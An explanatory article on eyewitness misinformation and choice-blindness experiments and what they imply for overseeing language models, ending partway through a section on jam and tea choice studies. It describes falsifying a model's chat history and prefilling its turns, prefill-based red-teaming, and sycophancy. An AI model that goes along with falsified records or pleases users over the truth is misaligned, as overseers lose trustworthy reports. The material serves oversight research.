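# What eyewitness misinformation and choice blindness research implies for language model oversight

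## Planted claims, swapped choices and how a language model holds its past

People often accept false claims about things they themselves saw or did. Since the 1970s, psychologists who study eyewitness testimony have measured the misinformation effect, the loss of accuracy when witnesses encounter false information about an event. Since 2005, other psychologists have studied choice blindness, the failure to notice that the option presented as one's own choice is not the one chosen. Both lines of research now bear on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A model works from a written record of its earlier output, and other people can alter that record. The people who check models depend on their memory of what they read and which answer they preferred. AI researchers use the term "oversight" for this checking, whether people or other models do it, in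 training or in use.

A student at the University of Washington watches a set of colour slides in which a red Datsun drives along a side street, waits at a stop sign, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian on the crosswalk. She then fills in a questionnaire in which one question mentions in passing a yield sign where the car stopped, although the slides showed a stop sign. A little later she has to pick which of two nearly identical slides she saw, one with a stop sign and the other with a yield sign.

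In a Swedish experiment, a man looks at two photographs of women's faces and points to the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter lays both pictures down, slides the one he rejected across the table for him to pick up, and asks why he chose it.

### How the two experiments work

Loftus, Miller and Burns, in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), used the accident slides in a three-step procedure: an event, false information about it, and a memory test. The event was a series of 30 slides, each shown for about three seconds. Half the viewers saw the Datsun at a stop sign and half saw it at a yield sign, so that a general preference for one sign could not be mistaken for memory.

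The false information came in a 20-item questionnaire. Question 17 asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it stood at the stop sign, or, in other copies, the yield sign. The sign named in the question matched the slides for some participants but not for others. The wording matters because the question is about the other car and mentions the sign as an accepted fact. Psychologists use the term post-event information for anything, true or false, that a witness hears or reads about an event after seeing it. The participants then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated short story. In the test, they looked at 15 pairs of slides and chose the slide they had seen before from each pair.

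The team designed several details of the procedure to rule out less interesting explanations. In a pilot study they had shown the critical slides one at a time and asked for a yes or no, and most people said yes to whichever came first, so they switched to showing the slides in pairs. In later experiments a further group answered a version of question 17 that mentioned only an intersection. Without this baseline, nobody could separate the harm done by false information from ordinary forgetting or from the help given by a true reminder.

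A harder worry is that people might remember the correct sign but pick the other one to please the experimenter. Loftus and colleagues therefore ended one experiment by explaining its purpose and asking separately which sign people had seen and which sign the questionnaire had mentioned, so that anyone who had just gone along could say so. The same doubt applies to language models, which may give up or shape an answer to agree with the user, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

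Even when the groups differ clearly, the basic design cannot show what happened in memory. Participants may never have formed a memory of the stop sign, so the question filled a gap. The yield sign may have replaced the stop sign in memory. Or both memories may survive, and participants recall the newer one at the test.

It has nonetheless become the standard one. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of work from 1975 to 2025, draws on 480 studies that follow the three steps. Researchers have changed the materials more than the steps. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) showed people a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, and in a second session gave them statements from fellow witnesses instead of a questionnaire. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) write in *The history of an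 idea* that, outside the laboratory, false details reach witnesses through other people's memories, slanted questions and the media.

The photograph experiment comes from a different tradition, closer to stage magic. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to judge 15 pairs of faces each. On three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other face, using a second card hidden behind the photographs on show. When the participant pointed, he laid the photographs down and slid the hidden card across, covering the chosen picture with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card and immediately had to explain the choice. The team also asked for reasons on three ordinary pairs, for comparison. They varied how long people could look (two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they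 liked) and how alike the two faces were, since missing a swap between very similar faces would prove little.

An experiment of this kind needs a rule for what counts as noticing. Detection is concurrent if the participant notices the swap when it happens, and retrospective if they report it only when asked afterwards. Retrospective detection is harder to interpret because someone who says in the final interview that a picture had seemed odd may have kept quiet at the time, or may be picking up the interviewer's hint. A participant who catches one swap also starts watching for the next, so the team calculated detection rates a second time without the trials that followed a first detection.

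The reasons participants give are also evidence. Independent raters who didn't know the type of trial classified the reasons and scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, but the content can be more informative than the tone. If a man chose a blonde woman and explains that he liked her dark hair, that reason cannot have guided his choice. It is a confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own act or memory. If he praises a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face, his reason reflects his original choice. Remarks about a nose or a personality could apply to either woman, so they don't show whether he is confabulating or describing his original choice.

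The witness is given a false statement about something in the world, and researchers measure whether she answers correctly at the test. The man with the photograph is subjected to a false attribution, which means telling a person (or a model) that it made a choice or statement it did not make. The experimenter does this moments after the choice and can do it without speaking, just by handing him the card. Researchers then measure whether he objects and, if he does not, what reasons he gives.

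### Judging where a memory came from

A widely used account of the witness's error is based on source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered item came from, such as seeing, reading or imagining it. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, that memories do not usually include a record of their origin, so people infer it from what the memory contains. Memories of perceived events tend to include more detail about sights, places and times than memories of imagined events, which retain more trace of the effort of imagining. People therefore take a detailed memory for something they saw, but the two kinds overlap, and some dreams are remembered more vividly than some real events.

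People make this inference routinely. *Monitoring what is real*, a study of such judgements, gives the example of someone who remembers a news story as sound without pictures and concludes that it came from the radio rather than television. People also rely on plausibility. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, a reader recalls a statement and decides that it must have been in a left-wing newspaper because it agrees with the paper's politics. Guesses like this are usually right as long as the world matches the person's expectations.

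Most such judgements are quick. A person can also slow down and check, as when somebody vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town. Johnson and Mitchell note that people are more likely to check when a mistake would be serious. Errors are more common when two sources are similar, and when the person is distracted, rushed or using lax standards. In Johnson and Mitchell's framework, the same process produces right and wrong attributions, so a mistaken memory can feel the same as an accurate one.

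The student who saw the slides associates a yield sign with the Datsun and the street corner, where such a sign is entirely plausible. Nothing in that association shows that the sign came from the wording of question 17.

The account fits the swapped photograph less well, because the person is holding the false evidence and two memories don't have to compete. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the mechanism, but they described choice blindness as an extension of change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene.

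### Where a model's past lies

Information about a language model's past can be stored in its weights, in its context window, or in notes that a program later loads into the context window.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the knowledge that training leaves in them parametric memory. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation, so they keep no record of it. They do hold tendencies, so a model that picked one of two answers this morning may well pick it again tonight. That consistency is a possible basis for noticing that a record is out of character.

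The context window is the text a model can read while it produces its next words. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, search results, the model's own earlier replies and, in many systems, its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. In the company's current flagship models it holds up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When the window is nearly full, the application can ask the model to summarise the conversation and then continue from the summary alone, which Anthropic calls compaction. If the summary omits or garbles something, the model can no longer read the original.

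Stored notes carry information from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, describes a setup in which the model looks through a directory of files before it starts a task and writes new ones as it works. The developer controls the storage, and when the model requests a file, it reads whatever text the developer's program sends back. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, ordinary users can also open, edit or delete each memory file, and a correction in one carries into every later conversation. A mistake in a file would carry over in the same way.

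Developers can edit the chat history just as easily. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, another developers' guide, explains that the service by default keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose a user asks which of two summaries, A or B, is better, and the model picks B because its dates are right. After an unrelated exchange about converting miles to kilometres, the user asks which summary the model preferred, and why. Before sending that last question, the developer changes the model's first answer, still labelled "assistant", so that it favours A for being shorter.

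If a model chose B but the transcript is changed to show that it chose A, the model has no separate memory of choosing B. When asked about its choice, it will give a false answer if it is faithful to the transcript. Nobody has to break into a system to make this change. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers may write such messages themselves. Unlike a human memory, a line in a transcript has a label of origin, but the label shows only who the text is attributed to, not who wrote it.

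A prefill is text that someone else wrote and placed in the conversation as if the model had produced it. Anthropic's guide uses the word more narrowly, for text at the end of the conversation that the model then continues. For example, a developer might supply the start of a multiple-choice answer, up to the bracket, so that the next character is a letter. Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept this kind of prefill, and later ones return an error. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use the broad sense in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They altered a model's reasoning or the first words of its answer, or invented a complete earlier turn, as in the five-line example. Inventing an earlier turn is still possible with models that reject an unfinished last message.

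Safety researchers use prefills deliberately, for example to start a model on some misconduct and see whether it continues. The method loses its value if the model can tell that the text is foreign. Wang and colleagues therefore measure two reactions separately. Prefill detection means identifying the text as foreign when asked, and prefill resistance means moving away from the position the text takes. Suppose a model consistently prefers independent video games to blockbusters, and researchers insert a speech praising blockbusters into its history. The model may return to favoring independent games without identifying the speech as foreign, or it may identify the speech as foreign and still favor blockbusters.

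A recent restriction makes it harder to edit a model's history. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and for newer accounts on several other models, the service checks that everything before a stored block of reasoning has not changed since the model produced that block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that if something has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning, in which case the model answers from the altered history without seeing its old reasoning. Anthropic introduced the check to prevent illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's output to train another. Any protection of the model's own record is a side effect, and the check cannot detect edits to a history that has no reasoning blocks.

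### Who does the checking

Oversight begins in training, when paid raters read a prompt and two answers from a model and pick the better answer. Developers use many such preferences to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. They then use the scores to train the language model or to select among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

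Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes the usual mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. The formula allows for some noise in those choices. Wu argues that, in practice, developers also assume that a preference does not depend on who gives it or how the question is put, so one judgement per pair is enough. Choice blindness challenges this assumption. If a rater fails to notice a swap and the system stores the wrong answer as the preferred one, the reward model learns from the reversed label as it would from any other.

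Developers can also give the comparison to an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares model outputs. The comparison then depends on the transcript instead of human memory. The judge's verdict is in its context window, where a later message can misreport it, so an LLM judge is both an overseer and a system whose past others can falsify.

After training, people with other work to do check the model's output, such as an engineer who approves code, an editor who compares a summary with the original, or an official who signs a report the model drafted. Their risk is closer to an eyewitness's than to a rater's. If someone reads a document and then a model's summary of it, the summary is post-event information, and they may later remember a detail that appeared only in the summary as having come from the document. Someone who reads only the summary can also be misled, but has no memory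 of the document for it to distort.

We need separate evidence on whether a model adopts false claims about its past and whether a human reviewer adopts false claims about what they read or chose. A model might correct the altered line in its transcript while the person checking it defends an answer they had rejected. A reviewer can also remember everything accurately while reading a model's fluent reasons for a choice the model never made.

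## Experiments on misleading information and eyewitness memory

Four years before the stop-sign study, Loftus and Palmer (1974) found in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* that a single verb in a question could change what witnesses reported. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each one how fast the cars were going. The question said the cars "hit" each other for nine of the students, and used "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" for the rest. Average estimates ran from 31.8 miles per hour for "contacted" to 34.0 for "hit" and 40.8 for "smashed". The real speed had much less influence. Four of the films showed staged crashes, and the average estimates were 37.7 for the one at 20 miles per hour and 39.7 and 36.1 for the two at 40.

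Someone unsure whether a car was going 30 or 40 may choose between them based on the verb alone, so the pair ran a second experiment to test whether the verb could lead people to remember something absent from the film. They showed 150 students a four-second crash, then asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed. Students who guessed a higher speed were also more likely to report glass, but among students with similar speed estimates, "smashed" still raised the chance of a yes by about 12 percentage points.

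Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people perceive and what they hear later merge over time into one memory, so that they cannot tell which source a given detail came from. Their results are also compatible with some students inferring the glass rather than remembering it. Two thirds of the "smashed" group said they had not seen broken glass, and a student who remembered little except that the cars had smashed might reasonably infer that there was some.

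In the 1978 road sign experiments, the question itself contained the false detail. The first experiment had 195 students. Those whose questionnaire named the sign they had seen picked the correct slide 75 percent of the time, while those whose questionnaire named the other sign did so 41 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Loftus and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 70.8 to 55.3 percent, with a new set of slides and written descriptions that, for example, replaced a pair of skis leaning against a tree with a shovel. They suggested that people imagine their own shovel while reading and can reject the one on the test slide because it looks different, whereas stop signs look alike.

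The team also checked whether students had just gone along with the questionnaire. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only two (12 percent) said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. This is only modest evidence that the rest had not just gone along, since a student had to remember both the slide and the wording of a passing question to give this answer. Even among students who had picked the right slide, only 43 percent got both parts right.

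Another check tested whether the sign had ever entered memory. Ninety people filled in a diagram of the accident right after the slides, and 45 percent drew or named the correct sign. When the diagram included a car near the intersection, which drew attention to the corner, the figure rose above half. Many viewers therefore had the sign in memory at first. Researchers long disputed what happened to that memory once viewers had read question 17.

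### Altered memory or accepted suggestion

Loftus first thought that the new information replaces the old. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993), a master's thesis on the dispute, compares this to saving a changed computer file under its old name. In the rival view, the changed file gets a new name and the original survives, though it may be hard to find. Bekerian and Bowers (1983) found some support for the rival view. When they showed the test slides in the same order as the original series, the misinformation effect disappeared, perhaps because the order helped people remember what they had seen.

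In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard experiment gave no reason to believe either explanation. In their version, misled participants see slides of a man using a hammer, read a narrative in which the tool is a screwdriver, and then choose between hammer and screwdriver on the standard test. McCloskey and Zaragoza pointed out that the misled group can do badly on this test even if the narrative does not affect anyone's memory of the hammer.

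Suppose 100 people read a neutral narrative that mentions only "a tool", and 40 of them remember the hammer. The other 60 guess, and half of them are right, so the group scores 70 percent. Another 100 people read a narrative that mentions a screwdriver, and again 40 remember the hammer and choose it. Of the 60 who have forgotten it, suppose 30 recall the screwdriver from the narrative and choose that, having no reason to doubt it. The other 30 guess, and 15 are right. The misled group scores 55 percent, 15 points below the controls, even though just as many people remember the hammer.

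McCloskey and Zaragoza's remedy was a modified test that offers a choice between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody has seen or read about. The 30 people who would have chosen the screwdriver have to guess, like everyone else who forgot the hammer, and the misled group scores 70 percent, the same as the controls. If the narrative had erased the hammer from some people's memories, the misled group should score lower than the controls on this test. The table includes this case, assuming that 10 of the 40 people who remember the hammer lose that memory.

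| Group | Hammer or screwdriver | Hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, no memory lost | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, 10 of 40 memories lost | 47.5% | 65% |

On the modified test, misled participants did as well as controls. Zaragoza, McCloskey and a colleague reported the same result in 1987 using a recall test that ruled out the planted item as an answer.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the stop-sign result. Let m be the share of students who remember the sign, and a the share of the others who accept whichever sign the question mentions. The expected scores are

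misled group: m + (1 − m)(1 − a)/2

correctly informed group: m + (1 − m)(1 + a)/2

Setting these equal to 0.41 and 0.75 gives m = 0.16 and a = 0.40. If 16 percent of the students remembered the sign and 40 percent of the rest trusted the questionnaire, the experiment would produce the same results even if no one's memory had changed. The 16 percent seems low, since 45 percent of viewers could draw the right sign immediately after the slides, though some of them would have forgotten it during the 20 minutes before the test. McCloskey and Zaragoza also allowed for people who remember both versions and choose the written one, because they trust it more than their own memory or want to please the experimenter.

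The distinction matters when someone reads a document and then a model's summary of it. If readers accept false details from the summary mainly where they have forgotten the original, closer reading would prevent most of the harm. But if the false details impair accurate memories, careful readers are at risk too.

Critics of the modified test replied that it can miss real damage to memory. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994) explain in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments with short retention* that a person who easily remembers the screwdriver may report it and stop searching their memory. When the test leaves out the screwdriver, the same person keeps searching and may remember the hammer. Consistent with this, a 1989 experiment by Loftus and others found that misled participants were as accurate as controls on the modified test but slower,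 whether they chose the right object or the wrong one.

The modified test sometimes shows a memory loss. Belli and colleagues list several experiments that found a loss with conspicuous objects and three to seven days between event and test, although others using similar conditions found none. Earlier experiments with objects at the edge of the scene and less than half an hour's delay had not found a loss. In 1989, Chandler used pictures that were much harder to tell apart. People saw one part of a lily pond, then another part, and later had to choose between the first and a third. Seeing the second picture made them worse at recognising the first, and they could not simply have chosen the second because it was not an option.

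Belli and colleagues tested whether misleading information damages memory by letting people report everything they remembered. In their first experiment, 72 students saw slides and then read a narrative that was wrong about two of four objects. For example, a student might see a man hide a calculator under a hammer in his toolbox and then read that the tool was a screwdriver. The students took a recall test 12 minutes after the slides ended. The experimenter told them that the narrative had been inaccurate in places and asked them to write down both versions of a detail if they remembered two. Even students who trusted the narrative therefore had no reason to leave out the hammer. The students still recalled only 36.8 percent of the objects that the narrative had got wrong, compared with 47.2 percent of the others.

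Part of this gap could be guesswork, because students with no other answer in mind are more likely to guess correctly. The researchers tested this on 36 people whose slides did not show the objects. Their guesses would have scored 7.8 percent on control questions and 2.8 percent on misled ones, a difference about half the size of the original gap. When the researchers dropped the two objects that people guessed most readily and two that hardly anyone recalled, recall was still lower for misled items (36.5 percent) than for control items (49.0 percent). All four of their experiments found poorer recall for misled items. The impairment is fairly small, but McCloskey and Zaragoza's account does not allow for it.

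More recently, Wiechert and colleagues gave participants in one of their online experiments a reason to report the true traffic sign if they remembered it. Participants chose among four signs and bet points on their answers according to their confidence. The misinformation effect shrank but did not disappear. In a further experiment, the team reversed the order of the original and misleading material, and the effect disappeared. They interpret this as support for theories in which later information overwrites or blocks earlier information, and as evidence against the idea that people report whichever version is more active in memory. However, they caution that the order itself may have produced the result. In an older study, Lindsay and Johnson still found errors when people read the misleading text before seeing the picture.

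*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* finds a large average gap between misled and control groups, 0.735 standard deviations across 59,079 participants. The effect varied so much between studies that the paper suggests treating it as a set of related phenomena. It was larger in studies where the control group was more accurate. If only people who had forgotten the detail accepted the false one, the effect should be smaller in those studies, because better memory leaves fewer people to persuade. In the hammer example, the gap is 15 points when 40 percent remember, and it would fall to 5 points if 80 percent did. Studies with accurate controls may differ in other ways, such as the type of test, but acceptance by people who forgot is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

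### Asking where the detail came from

Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson approached the dispute by studying source monitoring, which is how people judge where a memory came from. In a 1989 experiment that Nuest describes in detail, participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it. For half of them, the text mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Half of each group then took a recognition test, answering yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The others had to say whether each object had appeared in the picture, in the text, in both or in neither. The misinformation effect appeared on the yes/no test, where misled participants claimed to have seen objects they had only read about, but not on the source test.

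The yes/no question asked what was "present in the picture", so a reader who trusted the text could say yes while knowing that the object came from the text. The source test included the option "only in the text", which was a hint that such objects existed. Lindsay and Johnson repeated the experiment with a yes/no question about what people remembered seeing, and without the hint, and got the same results.

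Many people who give the planted answer therefore still have the information they need to reject it. An object on the list feels familiar, and on a yes/no test that is enough for a quick yes. A question about the source makes people consider what else they remember, such as the sentence that mentioned the object.

Lindsay and Johnson tested people immediately, whereas witnesses in court testify after a delay. Nuest added a one-week delay to the procedure and expected the source test to fail, but it still prevented the effect. He also found that people with vivid mental imagery remembered the picture better but were easier to mislead, perhaps because they had pictured the text as they read it. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people, with the misleading text producing errors on the yes/no test but none on the source test.

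Other experiments show that a source question does not always stop people from mistaking a suggestion for something they saw. Zaragoza and Lane found in 1994 that participants on a source test often claimed to have seen things that the experimenters had only suggested. In the recall experiment by Belli and colleagues, students could write a detail twice to indicate that they had both seen and read it. They did so for 11 of the 117 planted details they recalled, which is a minority, but in each case the student believed that a suggested object had been in the slides.

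Lindsay's 1990 experiment is harder to explain by participants' trust in the narrative. Before a recall test about a set of slides, he truthfully told participants that any answers the narrative had given to the test questions were wrong and that they should not report them. Anyone who knew that a detail came from the narrative therefore had reason to leave it out. He also varied how easily participants could tell the two sources apart. Some heard the narrative soon after the slides and took the test two days later. Others heard it two days after the slides, in different circumstances, immediately before the test.

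Participants were told to reject the details planted in the narrative. Those for whom the narrative was easy to distinguish from what they had seen rarely reported the planted details, but the others still reported some of them as things they had seen. Politeness and trust cannot explain this, given the instruction, so these participants had most plausibly mistaken the source of the details. Both groups recalled true details less well when the narrative had contradicted them.

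McCloskey and Zaragoza were thus right that the standard test exaggerates the damage to memory. The later experiments show that misinformation does make the original detail harder to retrieve, though less than the standard test suggests, and that people sincerely mistake where a detail came from. How much each effect contributes to errors depends on how well people remember the event, how similar the two sources are and what the test requires people to do.

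### When people are easier to mislead

In 1986 Tousignant and colleagues proposed a principle that connects many of the results on susceptibility to misinformation. They suggested that a recollection is more likely to change if the person does not immediately notice that new information contradicts it. Anything that weakens the memory of the event, or keeps the person from scrutinizing the false version, should therefore make the recollection more likely to change. A witness who does notice the contradiction may still decide that the other source must be right.

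The classic test of delay is the largest of the 1978 experiments by Loftus and colleagues, with 648 students. They tested students at intervals of up to a week after the slides and gave them the questionnaire either right after the slides or just before the test. Excluding students tested immediately, misled students chose correctly 46 percent of the time with the early questionnaire and 31.5 percent with the late one. This comparison can't separate the effect of a longer gap after the event from that of a shorter gap before the test, because the late questionnaire involved both. The team acknowledged this in a footnote and explained that a better design would have needed nearly three times as many students.

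One result from the same experiment favors McCloskey and Zaragoza. Students whose questionnaire did not mention a sign were up to 87 percent correct immediately after the slides, but by the second day they were guessing. At the longer delays, students had little or no memory of the sign left to alter, so low scores among misled students must largely reflect people adopting the sign mentioned in the questionnaire. Students given false information shortly before the test were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

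In 1977, Dooling and Christiaansen found that when people read about a famous person, misleading information distorted their memory more if it came before the delay than after it. Loftus and colleagues had no good explanation for why this result differed from those of experiments where late misinformation did more harm, beyond noting that readers already know a lot about a famous person and nothing about a sign on a street corner.

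Poor encoding, in which an event is not properly stored in memory to begin with, has similar effects. In their 2025 review, Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people were drunk when they watched a video of a man grabbing a woman's bag in a park. A week later, sober, they were more likely than the others to accept suggestions about it. Going without sleep before watching a crime also increased later errors. The effect depends on whether the person poorly encodes the event or the misinformation. Someone who drinks after the event, while hearing the misinformation, can be harder to mislead, presumably because they remember less of the misinformation. The evidence on alcohol is mixed, and one meta-analysis found no significant rise in the number of wrong details that people recall after watching an event drunk.

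For similar reasons, details at the edge of a scene are easier to falsify in memory than central ones. In the drawing test, people left out the sign on the corner until a sketched car directed their attention to it, which showed that the sign was peripheral to the accident at the crosswalk. When most people remember a detail well, reading a false version can even improve later memory of the original. A reader who notices the contradiction thinks about the true detail again and can remember noticing it.

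The apparent source of the false detail also matters. When the 1978 team changed skis to a shovel in their text, they presented it as written by someone who had much more time to look at the slides. In 1980, Dodd and Bradshaw instead attributed misleading information to someone with a stake in the case, and it lost most of its effect. People evidently give some weight to the source if they know who it is and think about it at the time.

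The effect of repeating misinformation is less settled. Mitchell and Zaragoza (1996) showed participants a film of a burglary and a police chase, then asked questions that included false details either once or three times. Three exposures produced clearly more errors than one, and varying how the details were presented, for example in writing and on video, produced more still. Later work has not always confirmed either finding. One experiment with an emotional film found no significant difference between single and repeated exposure, and a more recent set of experiments together with a meta-analysis found no added effect from varying the source.

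Personal characteristics are a limited guide to who will accept misinformation. Young children and older adults are more susceptible on average, and among Chinese students who saw slides of thefts, those with higher intelligence scores were somewhat harder to mislead. But people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their lives in unusual detail, accepted as much misinformation as other people. Susceptibility on one task is also a poor predictor of susceptibility on another. People who wrongly remembered a can of Pepsi after watching a man with a Coke were not especially prone to false memories for lists of words or for imagined objects. A good score on one test of suggestibility is therefore weak evidence that someone's memory will be reliable in a different setting.

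Witnesses also get false information from each other. In a 2003 study, Fiona Gabbert and colleagues had pairs of people watch what each took to be the same video of an event. The two versions were filmed from different angles, so each person could see some things the other could not. The pairs then discussed the video, and afterwards each person took a memory test alone. Of those who had discussed the video, 71 percent reported at least one detail that they could only have learned from their partner. Researchers call this memory conformity.

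The details that participants picked up from their partners in Gabbert's study were true of the partner's video, so the partners were not lying, and much of this information would have been useful if both had seen the same video. A person may adopt a partner's version to avoid an awkward disagreement, because they think the partner had the better view, or because they come to remember the detail as something they saw. Testing people alone reduces the influence of awkwardness but does not rule it out. Trusting a partner who seems to have had the better view is often sensible, and causes trouble only when somebody later counts the two witnesses as independent.

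### Whole events that never happened

In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether suggestion could create an entire memory, rather than just change a detail in one, such as a sign. They collected true childhood stories from the relatives of 24 people and, with the relatives' help, wrote a false one for each participant. In the false story, the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of six, cried, and was rescued by an elderly person and reunited with the family. Over a few interviews, about a quarter of the participants came to remember all or part of it. Many later experiments have used the method of this "lost in the mall" study to suggest other events, such as spilling a punch bowl at a wedding or being rescued from drowning.

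Murphy and colleagues repeated the study in Ireland in 2023 with 123 participants. They coded 35 percent as having a false memory of getting lost, compared with 25 percent in the original. The participants themselves also reported high rates of both believing in the event and remembering it. The researchers then showed the accounts to mock jurors, most of whom believed that the event had occurred and that the person truly remembered it.

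The basic finding is solid because it replicated with five times the original sample, but the rate of false memories depends on what counts as a memory. A participant may say that the event probably happened because their mother says so, add a few details on request, or describe the scene from their own point of view and insist that it happened. In 2015, Shaw and Porter reported that 70 percent of their participants had developed false memories of committing a crime in adolescence. Other researchers applied different criteria to the same data and classified 26 percent of participants as having false memories and 43 percent as having false beliefs without a memory of the event.

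In 2017, Scoboria and colleagues tried to get around this by coding the interview reports from eight published studies with a single scheme. They classed about 30 percent as false memories, and a further 23 percent of participants had accepted the event to some degree. In a review published the same year, Brewin and Andrews used different criteria. They estimated that studies of this kind produce some experience of recollection in 47 percent of participants on average, but that only 15 percent have an experience they would be likely to rate as a full memory. The figures of 15, 30 and 47 percent are less contradictory than they look because they measure different things. The 15 percent figure is the relevant one for a court deciding whether a confident and detailed account could be entirely false.

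Andrews and Brewin recoded the accounts from the Irish replication and raised a further objection in 2024, arguing that many of the supposedly false memories might consist of things that really happened. Many children get lost in a shop for a few minutes, and a relative may have forgotten or never known. Two replies followed in 2025, one from a group led by Wade and the other from Murphy and her colleague Greene. Both argued that memory is reconstructive, so false memories should be expected to contain real fragments. Loftus and colleagues side with the replies, which is unsurprising because Loftus ran the original study.

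The replies explain convincingly how such memories form, but they give less support to the headline rates. Someone who recalls a real fright in a supermarket and moves it to the mall has mistaken the source of a memory, which shows a weaker effect of suggestion than an invented childhood scene would. Planting events that cannot have happened should help to separate the two. In a 2002 study, 16 percent of participants who read a doctored advertisement remembered shaking hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland, which was impossible because he belongs to a rival studio. Even so, some of them may have met a different costumed character. In 2009, Otgaar and colleagues told children that they had been abducted, using a fake newspaper article as support, and 39 percent produced specific details, including a claim that nine or ten other people had been taken along. Another team planted events that had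 supposedly occurred when participants were two or ten years old, and had some success with both ages but more with the earlier one.

A doctored photograph or video can take the place of a relative's account. About half of the people who saw a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon reported remembering the flight. In 2009, Nash and Wade used a recent event instead. They had people play a simple card game and then showed them doctored video of themselves cheating. Many came to believe they had cheated, and some signed a false confession and described how they did it. The study tested only whether people believed and admitted that they had cheated, not whether they remembered it, but later experiments with doctored video found effects on memory as well.

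In 2022 Otgaar and colleagues misled people using only a false record of the participants' own earlier answers, without relatives or pictures. They gave participants a list of childhood events and asked which ones they had experienced. People who said they had never lost their swimming trunks later received a second list, which included that event among the ones they had supposedly confirmed. When they were asked to rate and describe each event, between 9 and 30 percent said they remembered losing the trunks.

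## Experiments on choice blindness

The people in the swimming-trunks study accepted a false record of answers they had given earlier. Johansson and colleagues tested whether people would accept a false record of a choice they had made only seconds before. They gave each person the photograph that person had just turned down, as if it were the one chosen. Most people took it without objecting, and psychologists still disagree about how many of them failed to notice the switch.

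The team dropped two of its 120 participants because a clumsy swap had shown them how the trick worked. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 at once, or 13 percent, even though the team counted any sign that they thought something had gone wrong. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to look at the faces, but even then, and with dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27 percent at once.

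Afterwards the experimenter asked increasingly specific questions, explained the swaps, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed some pick out the pictures. This brought the total to at most 26 percent, including swaps identified by people who also picked out unswapped pictures. Stopping the interview after asking whether anything seemed odd would have added only one swap to the 46 already counted.

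Before revealing that the faces had been swapped, the experimenter asked participants whether they would notice such a swap in a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would. A reviewer's confidence that they would spot a wrong record of their own decision is therefore weak evidence that they would.

The reasons people gave for choosing the swapped face were about as long as their reasons for real choices, and raters found them just as emotional, detailed and certain. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though in only 5 percent of those reports. A listener therefore cannot tell from how an explanation sounds whether the person really made the choice. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, in which people also make up many of their reasons for real choices. The result does not require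 this reading, because people may know why they made a real choice and still be able to invent a reason just as fluently for one they did not make.

The team had already tried the swap on a computer screen in three smaller studies. Participants noticed 19 percent of swaps between abstract patterns, 32 percent between women's faces and 37 percent between men's faces. In the study with men's faces, eye tracking showed that participants had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

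### Jam, tea and political opinions

Lars Hall and colleagues used the method in a supermarket in 2010. Shoppers tasted two jams, chose one, then tasted it again and explained their preference, but on some trials the researchers used the rejected jam for the second taste. According to *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018), a review for lawyers, two thirds of the shoppers did not notice the swap. The researchers also swapped teas that people had chosen by smell. For both products, people noticed more often when the options were easier to tell apart.

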